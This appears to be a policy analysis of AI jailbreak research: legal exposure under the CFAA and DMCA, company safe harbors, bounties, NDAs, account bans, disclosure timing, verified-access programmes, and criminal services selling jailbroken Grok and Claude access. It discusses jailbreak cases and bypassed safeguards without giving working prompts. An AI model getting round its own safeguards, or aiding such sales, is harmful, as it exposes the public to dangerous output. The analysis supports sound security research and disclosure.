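CNAS suggested a different set of axes in June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Three roughly overlap with Anthropic's: how many subjects the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange, throughout a conversation, or during a long task that an AI agent does by itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth but probably should, because an attacker who can keep an agent working on an intrusion for hours needs far less skill than one who has to piece together single answers.

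### Can a company fairly grade reports about its own model?

A provider has a reason to give jailbreaks low severity ratings, because a serious rating may require it to spend money on a repair, annoy its customers with more refusals or withdraw a product. Gleave's complaint that developers dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings is consistent with this. The one-way rule in Anthropic's draft doesn't remove this problem, because the company can give a jailbreak a low score for capability gain in the first place.

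Anthropic's best reply is what it did in June, when it showed the Amazon paper to an outside expert, named the models it had used for comparison, and let CAISI test the repaired safeguards. It also trained the new classifier even though it considered the jailbreak minor. Since then it has promised to start work on the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and to have staff watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

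These steps have some value, but Anthropic chose the expert and reported CAISI's verdict itself. It also took the steps under unusual pressure, with its best product offline and a stock market listing approaching. When Pliny made his claim a few days earlier, Anthropic alone defined the term, examined the evidence and announced the result. A student who emails a jailbreak to the company should expect treatment closer to Pliny's than to Amazon's.

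The government wasn't a neutral judge either, since it was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of Claude and an administration source dismissed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". Sacks denied that the earlier disputes had influenced the decision. A grader with no stake in the outcome would be more credible than either side, but it would need access to the model and enough technical staff to repeat the tests.

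## What protection do the law and safe harbors give researchers?

A person who jailbreaks a commercial AI model without permission could, in theory, face criminal charges, a lawsuit from the provider or an account ban. Protection against one often doesn't cover the others, because different people decide whether to prosecute, sue or ban. In the United States, a Justice Department policy makes federal charges unlikely. A provider can rule out its own lawsuit by offering a legal safe harbor. Only a technical safe harbor protects the account, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic clearly offers one to people who test their models uninvited.

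Testers are also more likely to lose their accounts than anything else, since the known cases all involve warnings, suspensions and bans. Longpre and colleagues argue that the legal risk is real too, but their examples mostly come from conventional computer security. Their closest example from generative AI is The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. In early 2024, OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself, not suing a safety tester, but a company might make the same allegation against a researcher.

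### Criminal charges

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), applies to people who access a computer "without authorization" or who exceed the access they have. Congress wrote it long before AI jailbreaks existed, and it is uncertain how the law applies to them.

The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* "reined in" the criminal use of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), according to Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he could use for his work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A jailbreak tester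 is in a similar position, having an account that gives access to the model but using it in a way the contract prohibits. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits, so a provider could still argue that its terms do this.

Federal prosecutors have a clearer rule in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, the chapter of the Department of Justice's manual that contains the 2022 policy. They may charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as files, folders, user accounts or databases, and the person knowingly entered an area they had no right to enter under any circumstances. Prosecutors also have to prove that the access itself was forbidden, not just that the person misused a service they were entitled to use.

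An ordinary jailbreak doesn't fit this description well. The tester gets a different answer from the same model through the same account, without opening anyone's files. A charge would be more plausible if the prompt exposed another customer's conversations. Safety classifiers complicate this a little, because the policy allows prosecutors to use a technical barrier as evidence that the defendant knew the access was forbidden, even if the barrier failed. But prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that a kind of answer is an area of a computer, and that argument seems weak.

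Under the policy, prosecutors should also decline a case if the evidence shows that the person was doing good-faith security research and intended to do so. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes this as the department's long-standing informal position, so the 2022 policy probably reassured researchers more than it reduced charges against them.

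This instruction covers only research into a "security flaw or vulnerability". Someone who tests whether a model discriminates against job applicants, or whether it will make fake intimate images, may not be studying security. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, as saying the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI, but had not received an answer when it launched its own safe harbor in January 2026.

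Jailbreaks are a borderline case. Defeating a safeguard seems like exploiting a security flaw, but one of OpenAI's vulnerability policies excludes jailbreaks from the category of technical security vulnerabilities. A prosecutor could cite that policy against a researcher, who could reply that the Justice Department's definition refers to promoting "security or safety" and that jailbreak research plainly concerns safety.

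The policy also gives defendants no right they can enforce in court, and the department can rewrite it. It guides federal prosecutors but doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer crime laws. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly generating certain content, particularly images and video, can be a crime in some places even for a red teamer, and a company can't waive a criminal law.

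A ban can make a tester's legal position worse. The Justice Department doesn't accept that breaking a site's terms of service, such as by lying on a dating profile, automatically ends a person's authorisation. But if the owner later revokes authorisation expressly, for instance in a cease-and-desist letter that the person receives and understands, the department treats any further access as unauthorised. A researcher who reads a ban notice and then opens a new account to keep testing therefore takes a greater risk than one who broke the usage policy for the first time. It's less clear whether a routine ban email is explicit enough, especially if it closes one account without telling the person to stay away.

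### Lawsuits and copyright law

The Justice Department's restraint doesn't stop a provider from suing. A provider could claim that the tester broke their contract, or sue under the CFAA. It could also try a claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so a provider might argue that its safeguards are such a measure. Wilful violations of section 1201 for commercial gain can also be crimes.

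The US Copyright Office reviews requests for exemptions from section 1201 every three years. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one to cover research into bias in generative AI. Academics supported the request, and the Justice Department and members of Congress wrote to the Office in favour of protecting AI researchers. In October 2024 the Office rejected the proposed exemption, which by then covered "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

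The Office's reasoning was more favorable to researchers than its decision. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law explains that the Office didn't consider several common techniques to be violations of section 1201 in the first place, including using jailbreak prompts, getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests, and opening a new account after a ban. If a company threatens a researcher under section 1201, the researcher can cite this reasoning.

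An exemption would have been safer, because a court could interpret the law differently from the Copyright Office. The Office's reasoning also doesn't cover a researcher who breaks encryption or a digital lock to study something other than security. And it concerns only section 1201, so the Office's view that a banned tester can open a new account without violating copyright law is no defence if a prosecutor or provider argues that the ban ended the tester's authorisation under the CFAA.

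The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office proposed to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine afresh (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). The exemption for security research should therefore continue. The Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. An AI research exemption will be hard to win if the Office keeps to its 2024 reasoning. Applicants must show that section 1201 harms or is likely to harm legitimate uses, and the Office has said that the section doesn't apply to the most common ways of testing a model.

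### The 2024 proposal

Since the law leaves these gaps, Longpre and colleagues asked companies to fill them voluntarily, and drafted wording for both kinds of safe harbor.

Under their legal safe harbor, a company promises not to threaten or sue anyone whose good-faith research follows its disclosure policy. It treats the research as authorised under the CFAA, makes no claim under section 1201 and waives any of its own terms that would prohibit the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that the research was in good faith. Researchers must report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period.

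The legal safe harbor depends on what people did, so a company doesn't have to decide in advance who counts as a researcher. Someone who claims to be a researcher but sells a jailbreak to criminals has broken the conditions, and the company can still sue. Longpre and colleagues therefore argue that malicious users would be no better protected than before. They consider it most important that the company doesn't have sole discretion over who acted in good faith, because it could otherwise withdraw protection from anyone who embarrassed it.

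This approach works well for lawsuits, which usually begin long after the event, but less well for bans. A provider that sees someone extracting instructions for a nerve agent has to decide quickly whether to cut them off, and can't wait three months to see if a careful report arrives. Longpre and colleagues recognise that the main difficulty with a technical safe harbor is telling researchers from attackers. They suggest that trusted organisations vouch for researchers beforehand, or that companies give suspended researchers a better way to appeal.

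A university or nonprofit could vouch for researchers by deciding who may test, and its researchers would use API keys that the provider can trace to it. The organisation would be responsible for any misuse of those keys, so it would have a reason to choose carefully. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for academics who study Meta's social media data. A company might pick only a few friendly organisations as partners, so Longpre and colleagues want the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources with researchers, to help choose them.

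For appeals, they want companies to publish their criteria, answer within a fixed time and give reasons, ideally with an independent reviewer. They also sketch a system that combines appeals with registration. Before starting, a researcher registers their name, institution, API key, timetable and the forbidden topics they plan to test. When the provider's software flags an account with no registration, the company can suspend it. If there is a registration, the company checks three things:

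- whether the account belongs to someone at a recognised research institution;
- whether the violations match the registered plan;
- whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing too early.

A company that still has concerns can suspend the account, but it has to tell the researcher's supervisor or the institution why. The researcher can then appeal and get a decision in perhaps 30 days.

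Registration would help a university laboratory far more than the people whose bans became public. Pliny the Liberator works under a pseudonym and could hardly register with a real name and a university email address. Reid Southen, a film artist, would also have struggled to show a research affiliation. The registration system depends heavily on who the researcher is, although the legal safe harbor was supposed to depend only on what they did. Longpre and colleagues expect registration to exclude "the vast majority of malicious actors", but they haven't tested this and call for more evidence about the trade-offs.

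The technical safe harbor is also less absolute than its name suggests. The company promises "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise good-faith researchers, and to restore their accounts if it does. It could therefore ban a researcher by mistake without breaking its promise, as long as it then restored the account. A company probably couldn't honestly guarantee more while software makes most of these decisions.

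### Seven companies in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues also compared the policies of seven AI companies. The table, now mainly of historical interest, shows their findings on three points.

| Company | Legal safe harbor | Explained why it blocked a prompt | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For security and some academic safety research | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | For security research, at its own discretion | No | None found |
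| Google | None | To some extent | None found |
| Meta | For security research, at its own discretion | No | None found |
| Cohere | No legal promise, but it allowed adversarial testing | No | None found |
| Inflection | None | To some extent | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, had the most permissive rule. It allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks if the tester immediately reported any forbidden output and used it only to document the result responsibly. This shows that a company can permit jailbreak testing in its ordinary usage policy without first approving each tester, although Cohere did not explicitly promise not to sue.

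OpenAI's entry improved during the survey because the company extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal. The researchers emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy treated research but got no reply.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) said that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Several of the same people wrote it, and it draws on the same survey, so it isn't independent confirmation. Anthropic has since introduced appeals, closing one of the gaps in the table, but it alone still decides whether a researcher acted in good faith.

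### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

In its disclosure policy, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic says it "will not pursue any legal action because of your research". The promise applies only if Anthropic decides, "in our sole determination", that the researcher has made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if people follow its rules. If it changes the policy, the old version still applies to flaws already reported.

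The larger problem for jailbreak researchers is that the policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models." Anthropic repeated both the legal promise and the exclusion of jailbreaks in its bug bounty rules of May 2026. Because the promise is limited to research "in accordance with this Policy", it may well not protect work that the policy excludes. Anthropic would look foolish if it invited jailbreak reports and then sued the people who sent them, which gives researchers some practical reassurance but not legal protection.

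Even if the policy did cover jailbreaks, it would be difficult to apply its condition that researchers not exploit a flaw further than is "minimally required" to prove that it exists. A single screenshot may be enough to prove a flaw in a website, but a tester may need dozens of harmful answers to show that a jailbreak works reliably and across several topics. Anthropic doesn't say how many would be too many.

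OpenAI's bug bounty rules, as of July 2024, were more generous. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from rewards but still promised safe harbor for "model issues research" that followed the rules. It also wrote that testers were "authorized to perform testing in compliance with this policy" and that the bounty policy took precedence over any conflicting agreement. A researcher could use the precedence clause to argue that permission under the bounty rules overrode the usage policy's ban on getting around safeguards.

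That argument has weaknesses. The rules limited testing to systems within the programme's scope and listed jailbreaks as out of scope, so OpenAI could say a jailbreak never complied with them. The usage policy's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" is also more than a year newer than those rules. On its general disclosure page, as of June 2026, OpenAI encourages "responsible vulnerability research" but offers no safe harbor there and refers people to the bounty programme. A careful researcher would ask OpenAI for written confirmation before relying on the 2024 wording.

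Some software companies make firmer promises. GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code, promises not to take civil or criminal action, or notify the police, over "accidental or good faith violations" of its bounty policy. It treats research that follows the policy as authorised under the CFAA and copyright law. Covering accidents is valuable because testers who make honest mistakes keep the protection.

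### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor that any of its customers can adopt for their AI systems. It already had one for conventional security research, which new programmes get by default. Companies have to switch the AI version on themselves, and can only switch it off through HackerOne.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* closes the main gap in the Justice Department's definition. It defines good-faith research to include looking for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" in an AI system, which clearly covers jailbreaks as well as tests for bias or false information. A company that adopts the statement promises not to sue or report researchers, even if they bypass its technical safeguards. It also exempts their work from conflicting parts of its terms of service and usage policy "on a limited basis".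 If someone else sues a researcher, the company will confirm, if asked, that the research was in good faith.

The protection covers only research that people report to the company while the programme is active, so someone who tests a model and publishes without reporting isn't covered. It doesn't bind other companies, which matters when a jailbreak works on several models. It may also exclude people who withhold their findings until they are paid, or who copy a system to build a competing product.

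HackerOne tells customers in its guidance that a company shouldn't decide by itself whether a researcher acted in good faith, and shouldn't remove protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice in security research. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but HackerOne left it out of the statement that companies adopt. A researcher could therefore cite the guidance in a dispute but couldn't hold the company to it.

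There is no public sign that a leading AI developer has adopted the AI safe harbor. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch. Its announcement mentioned Anthropic only as a customer, and OpenAI runs its bounty on Bugcrowd, a rival platform. Neither developer replied to CyberScoop's request for comment. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty policy from May 2026, the entries for the AI safe harbor and the older security safe harbor are both blank. Anthropic's previous disclosure programme, now closed, had adopted the security safe harbor. Anthropic therefore seems to have replaced a standard promise with its own wording, which makes it the sole judge of good faith.

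### Would any of these promises stop a ban?

The table compares the promises with the 2024 proposal. OpenAI's column describes the July 2024 rules.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Longpre and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers jailbreak research | Apparently not | Yes, if it follows the rules | Yes | Yes |
| Lifts the usage policy's restrictions | No | Arguably, because these rules take precedence | Yes, "on a limited basis" | Yes, for the research |
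| Protects the account | No promise | Not among its listed commitments | Not mentioned | Reasonable efforts, and reinstatement |

If a company had adopted HackerOne's statement, a researcher it banned would have a decent argument against the ban. Research that the company has exempted from its usage policy doesn't violate that policy, so the company can't fairly close the account for a violation. The exemption exists so that the rules don't "interfere with AI research", and a ban would interfere by cutting off access to the model.

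The company could answer that its promise not to enforce certain rules doesn't oblige it to keep anyone as a customer. Anthropic's consumer terms let it end access at any time, and OpenAI's let it close an account that could cause harm even if the user has broken no rule. A limited exemption from the usage policy doesn't obviously remove those powers. The researcher would have a good case in an appeal to the company, but a much weaker one in court.

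The software that flags accounts also doesn't apply a safe harbor unless someone has set it up to do so. Anthropic's security and biological bounties both identify testers by their HackerOne email addresses. Security testers must also include their HackerOne username in a header, a label attached to each request their software sends. A jailbreak researcher outside Anthropic's invited programmes has no equivalent label, so even a generous safe harbor might help only after the account has been banned.

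## What do bans, bounties and secrecy rules lead researchers to do?

Someone who has found a jailbreak can report it, publish it, sell it or keep quiet. A person who worries about losing an account can avoid commercial models and test only those that run on their own computer. Bans, bounties and non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) make some of these choices more attractive than others.

| Choice | Possible gains | Risks |
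|---|---|---|
| Report it to the provider | A bounty, a repair, sometimes public credit | A ban, an NDA with no end date, or no reply |
| Publish it | Attention, and pressure for a quick repair | A ban, a legal threat, and misuse by people who copy the method |
| Sell it | Money | Prosecution, and a share of the blame for what buyers do |
| Keep quiet | No new attention from the provider | The flaw stays open, and the earlier tests can still lead to a ban |
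| Test only local models | No account to lose | Hardware costs, and results that may not hold for commercial models |

Publishing research carries legal risks under trade secret law as well as hacking and copyright law. In July 2026, a US federal judge ordered the deletion of published research on exploiting iPhones on trade secret grounds, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The case wasn't about AI, but a jailbreaker who publishes a company's hidden instructions to its model might face a similar claim. Pliny the Liberator published what he described as Fable 5's internal instructions after the model's release in June, though Anthropic has not confirmed that they are genuine, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

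### What is a report worth to the researcher?

A simple formula gives the expected value of reporting a jailbreak:

**pB − qL − N**

Here p is the chance of being paid the bounty, B. Researchers have to identify themselves, which raises their chance of a ban by q, and L is what they lose if they are banned. N is the value of the publication they give up by signing an NDA.

Suppose a researcher who reports a biological jailbreak to Anthropic has a 5% chance of winning $35,000, the most the company pays for one. Reporting also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a ban that would cost the researcher $10,000, and it means giving up a publication worth $1,500. All these figures except the $35,000 bounty are invented. The expected bounty is $1,750, but the expected cost of a ban is $1,000 and the lost publication costs $1,500, so the researcher loses $750 on average by reporting.

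| Change to the example | Expected value of reporting |
|---|---|
| None | −$750 |
| Reporting adds no risk of a ban | +$250 |
| The researcher may publish after the repair | +$750 |
| Both of these | +$1,750 |
| The bounty rises to $50,000, with the ban risk and NDA unchanged | $0 |

In this example, a believable promise not to ban the researcher makes reporting worthwhile without a larger bounty. Without that promise, reporting is worthwhile only if the researcher thinks it adds less than 2.5 percentage points to the chance of a ban. Researchers have to guess how much it adds, and they may guess too high, since there is no well-documented case of a ban for a private report.

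OpenAI admitted in its safety documentation for GPT-5.5 that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" in cybersecurity and that its monitors may flag valuable defensive work. It also listed milder responses than a ban, including extra monitoring and stricter blocking, so the consequences of being caught may be less severe than researchers fear.

Few people would incur every loss in the formula. Researchers who would otherwise publish under their own names risk a ban either way, so reporting adds little to that risk, and those who would otherwise keep quiet have no publication to give up. The full $750 loss applies to someone who could publish anonymously and enjoy the attention without revealing which account they used.

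Bounties and the risk of a ban also tend to go to different people. Anthropic gives special accounts to the testers it accepts into its biological programme, so they should face little risk of a ban. Outsiders who use its public form don't have to sign an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't promise to pay them or let them keep their accounts. With the same invented figures, an outsider loses $1,000 on average and has no chance of a bounty.

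The formula leaves out conscience, which may be the main reason people report at all. A researcher who would pay $1,000 to prevent misuse of the jailbreak would report it even in the first example. The formula also omits the researcher's reputation with colleagues, legal risk and the time it takes to write a report. The hours spent finding a jailbreak matter a great deal when a researcher decides whether to start, but they don't affect the later decision to report it.

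### What did Anthropic's public challenge pay?

The average pay for jailbreak hunting can be very low. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in the company's public challenge of February 2025, the 339 participants who got past the first question held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. Anthropic paid $55,000, an average of about $15 an hour, but all of it went to four winning teams, some with only one member. Including people who failed the first question, 13,960 users spent more than 10,000 hours, which lowers the average to less than $5.50 an hour.

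Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day, so money didn't attract the first testers. All four successes came on the sixth and seventh days. The prizes may have kept the best testers working, but the later questions were hard enough to take days anyway.

Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first participant to answer every question and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid another $25,000 to two participants who met neither condition, and later named the winners. Participants had permission to test, public credit and a chance of money, so the results don't show how much effect each one had.

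Even someone with a working jailbreak may not qualify for a reward. Of the four winning entries, Anthropic judged one universal and another borderline. An earlier Anthropic bounty offered up to $15,000, and its 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding a universal jailbreak. According to HEAL Security, Anthropic also reported that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing before Fable 5's launch found no universal jailbreak. A 5% chance of payment would therefore be optimistic for someone who hasn't found anything yet.

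Payments can also be much smaller than the advertised maximum. OpenAI paid Adam Uzonyi $2,000 for reporting a conventional security flaw in ChatGPT that ranked in the highest priority class on Bugcrowd's scale. Uzonyi (2026) writes in *URGENT* that he was paid after his reports were reopened.

*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul et al., 2023) found that conventional bug hunters valued rewards and opportunities to learn most, and ranked reputation among their least important motives. Their biggest difficulties were with communication, such as companies not responding or disputing their findings. If jailbreakers are similar, a prompt and informative reply may attract more reports than public thanks would. But these hunters had chosen to work through bounty programmes, and people who post jailbreaks on X may care more about attention.

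HackerOne, whose business is running bounties, emphasises other motives. In its *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, a staff member described the researchers as driven by curiosity and creativity. That may be true of many of them, but it's also a convenient view for a company whose customers pay only for successful reports.

### Do NDAs put people off?

OpenAI's biological bounty drew complaints about secrecy and pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe reactions on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, as largely critical. Commenters objected that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One was interested in the subject but wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Others thought serious testers would want far more money or the right to publish.

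These comments don't show how many skilled people stayed away, because complaining is easy and some of the critics might not have applied, or been accepted, on any terms. But experienced security professionals share the objection. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why people would agree to stay silent in return for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them" when they might not be paid.

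In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 and kept the NDA. With the invented figures above, doubling the reward adds $1,250 to the expected value of a report, while dropping the NDA would add $1,500. OpenAI might therefore have attracted as many people by letting them publish, though it would have given up control over what they published and when.

A narrower NDA could preserve most of that control. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest an NDA that covers the full prompts and harmful answers but lets researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed. They also want exceptions for warning governments and other affected companies. Reporting outside the bounties already works somewhat like this. When the CERT Coordination Center published its note on two jailbreaks in April 2025, it credited the people who had reported them.

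### Why publish instead?

Some jailbreakers prefer publicity even when they have no account to lose. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, and launched a $500,000 challenge to find new risks in them. Pliny announced a jailbreak on X almost immediately instead of submitting it privately, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). Anyone could run gpt-oss without an OpenAI account, so fear of a ban probably doesn't explain his choice. He may have thought he had little chance of a prize, and the announcement added to his reputation.

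In July 2026, however, Pliny withheld what he claimed was a universal jailbreak. A jailbreaker who announces a success but not the method can still get attention without helping attackers, but nobody else can check the claim, and the provider doesn't learn what to fix.

### The market for jailbroken access

Criminals can make money from a jailbreak by selling access to the jailbroken model instead of the technique itself. This keeps the method out of customers' hands and brings in money every month. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that Kriminal, a chatbot marketed to cybercriminals, does this with Grok. In August 2026, its plans ranged from free to $99 a month, and the cheapest paid plan cost $12.99.

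The security company ThreatDown found Grok named as the main model in Kriminal's code, and the chatbot said it was Grok 4 when researchers questioned it. Chatbots are often wrong about which model they are, but the two findings together are fairly convincing. The code also mentions Claude, but ThreatDown found no other evidence that Kriminal uses it and couldn't tell how Kriminal had obtained access.

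Kriminal claimed more than 2,300 active users, a number nobody has verified. If a tenth of them bought the cheapest plan, the service would take in about $36,000 a year before costs, roughly Anthropic's highest bounty for one biological jailbreak. But Kriminal also claimed only about 18,400 messages, or eight per user. One customer on the top plan could supposedly send 1,800 a month, so Kriminal may have had very few regular customers.

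*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial tool for attacking computer systems on jailbroken Claude models.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report Anthropic's warning that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. That's plausible, but neither Kriminal nor Trim is known to have bought a jailbreak from a disappointed bounty hunter. ThreatDown's researchers say Kriminal exploits the general weakness of AI safeguards and has no new technique. A seller who can get by with a cheap, well-known jailbreak has little reason to pay $35,000 for a better one. Higher bounties may still attract skilled people who would otherwise ignore jailbreaks, but they probably won't shrink this market much.

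### How long should a jailbreak stay secret?

The main argument for secrecy is that attackers can use a published jailbreak until the provider fixes the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack plans.

Even partial information can help attackers. In October 2026, news leaked of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. One of the security firms that had reported the flaws then mistakenly published a video of its attack working. According to Willison, the video contained few technical details, but copies spread after the firm deleted it, and they helped other people develop working attacks sooner.

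When PHP's developers published a fix, website owners still had to install it, but OpenAI or Anthropic can change the safeguards on a hosted model for every user at once. The need for secrecy can therefore end sooner, as long as other companies have fixed the same flaw in their models. This doesn't apply to open models, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Secrecy also helps less when attackers can easily find another jailbreak. FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Keeping one more jailbreak of such a model secret would hardly slow an attacker down. Secrecy could make a big difference when a well-defended model has only one known jailbreak.

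The argument for a time limit is that a company without one can postpone a repair indefinitely. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes flaws that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found in AI tools. Companies fixed some of them but left an "alarming number" unfixed after 90 or 120 days, and Rehberger then published his findings. Many of the flaws were prompt injections. Companies are more willing to accept reports of these than of jailbreaks, so jailbreak reports may well fare worse.

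A company can also be wrong about whether it has fixed a flaw. On 5 December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's claim that Claude was still vulnerable to a jailbreak called Inception, which Anthropic had marked "resolved". He said exactly the same prompts worked and the company hadn't answered his emails. This is one person's account, and the repair may have worked on an earlier model and failed on a later one. Inception is also the name of one of the two jailbreaks in CERT's 2025 note. If it is the same one, more than a year and a half of publicity didn't lead to a lasting repair, though it made it easier for outsiders to check whether the flaw was fixed.

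Researchers who feel ignored sometimes publish without waiting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention an independent researcher who released details of six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and present the episode as a warning to companies that make legal threats or break their promises. A strict NDA binds only those who sign it, so it may silence cooperative researchers without stopping angrier ones from publishing.

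A fixed embargo of a few months deals with most of these concerns, especially if the researcher and the company can extend it while the company fixes an unusually dangerous flaw. Afterwards, the researcher could describe the weakness and the company's response without publishing prompts that might still work elsewhere. Researchers have little reason ever to publish a model's answers about biological weapons, because people can judge a company's safeguards without them.

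### Does fear of bans deter research?

Fear of bans probably deters some research, but the evidence is mostly informal testimony. Longpre and colleagues relied on conversations that leave out people who gave up before starting, which could make the problem look smaller than it is. But researchers who want better protection have a reason to emphasise their fears, and some may have dropped projects for other reasons as well.

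Researchers' behavior is also hard to interpret. Many use open models, which carry no risk of a ban but also let them inspect the weights and repeat an experiment on exactly the same version. The security researcher Matt Brown switched to his own hardware because of blocked requests and changing rules, not a ban. The bans over reverse engineering may have frightened other researchers, but nobody has measured how many stopped work.

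Thousands of people tested a model with permission in Anthropic's challenge. The turnout doesn't show how many would have done so without permission, and many jailbreakers post their results on X despite the rules.

Bans probably deter some people much more than others, and may discourage careful researchers more than attackers. A university laboratory may lose months of work on a shared account, and its members may not be willing to get around a ban. A hobbyist with a free account loses almost nothing and can open another. Criminals who expect to lose accounts can treat them as a business expense.

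A provider could test how the threat of a ban affects reporting by promising in writing not to ban people who report jailbreaks of one model, then comparing the number and quality of reports with those for a similar model without the promise. A survey would also help if it included qualified people who had never tested a commercial model and asked them why.

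## Can verified access and independent coordinators solve the problem?

OpenAI and Anthropic let some security professionals use their models with looser safeguards after checking who they are and what they do. This verified access should spare defenders many blocked requests, but it doesn't permit them to jailbreak the models. Independent coordinators can make reporting easier by passing one report to every affected company, but they have no power over what those companies do with the researcher's account.

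### How Anthropic verifies security professionals

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally had one level of access. By 6 October 2026, Anthropic had introduced three tiers for its newer models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
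| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work, and organisations must also confirm that they protect their accounts, for example by replacing API keys at least every seven days.

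The higher tiers require background checks and proof of competence. An established testing firm might show a recent credit for a flaw in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A small firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent test report or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

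Approval loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the filters for biology stay in place. Every tier prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Customers may work on their own systems or hunt for bugs under the rules of someone else's bounty programme, but a firm needs a second approval to use its access for clients.

One recipient published Anthropic's September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). The approval covered only one organisation's account and the uses described in the application. Anthropic warned that its safeguards might still block some legitimate work, and offered a form for disputing those blocks. It continued to block ransomware and command-and-control systems, which attackers use to direct hacked computers. The October list of prohibitions doesn't mention command-and-control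 systems. Red teams use them in simulated attacks, so Anthropic may have relaxed this rule for the higher tiers.

In return, customers accept closer monitoring. Anthropic keeps their data, with some exemptions, and by default the programme requires human review of automated safety flags. That could help a careful researcher, since ordinary users can't count on a person reading their conversations before a ban. Anthropic alone decides whether to withdraw access after a violation. Withdrawal presumably returns the customer to the standard safeguards, a much milder penalty than losing the account.

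### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI started a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general models without the separate filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specially for security work, which also refuse less.

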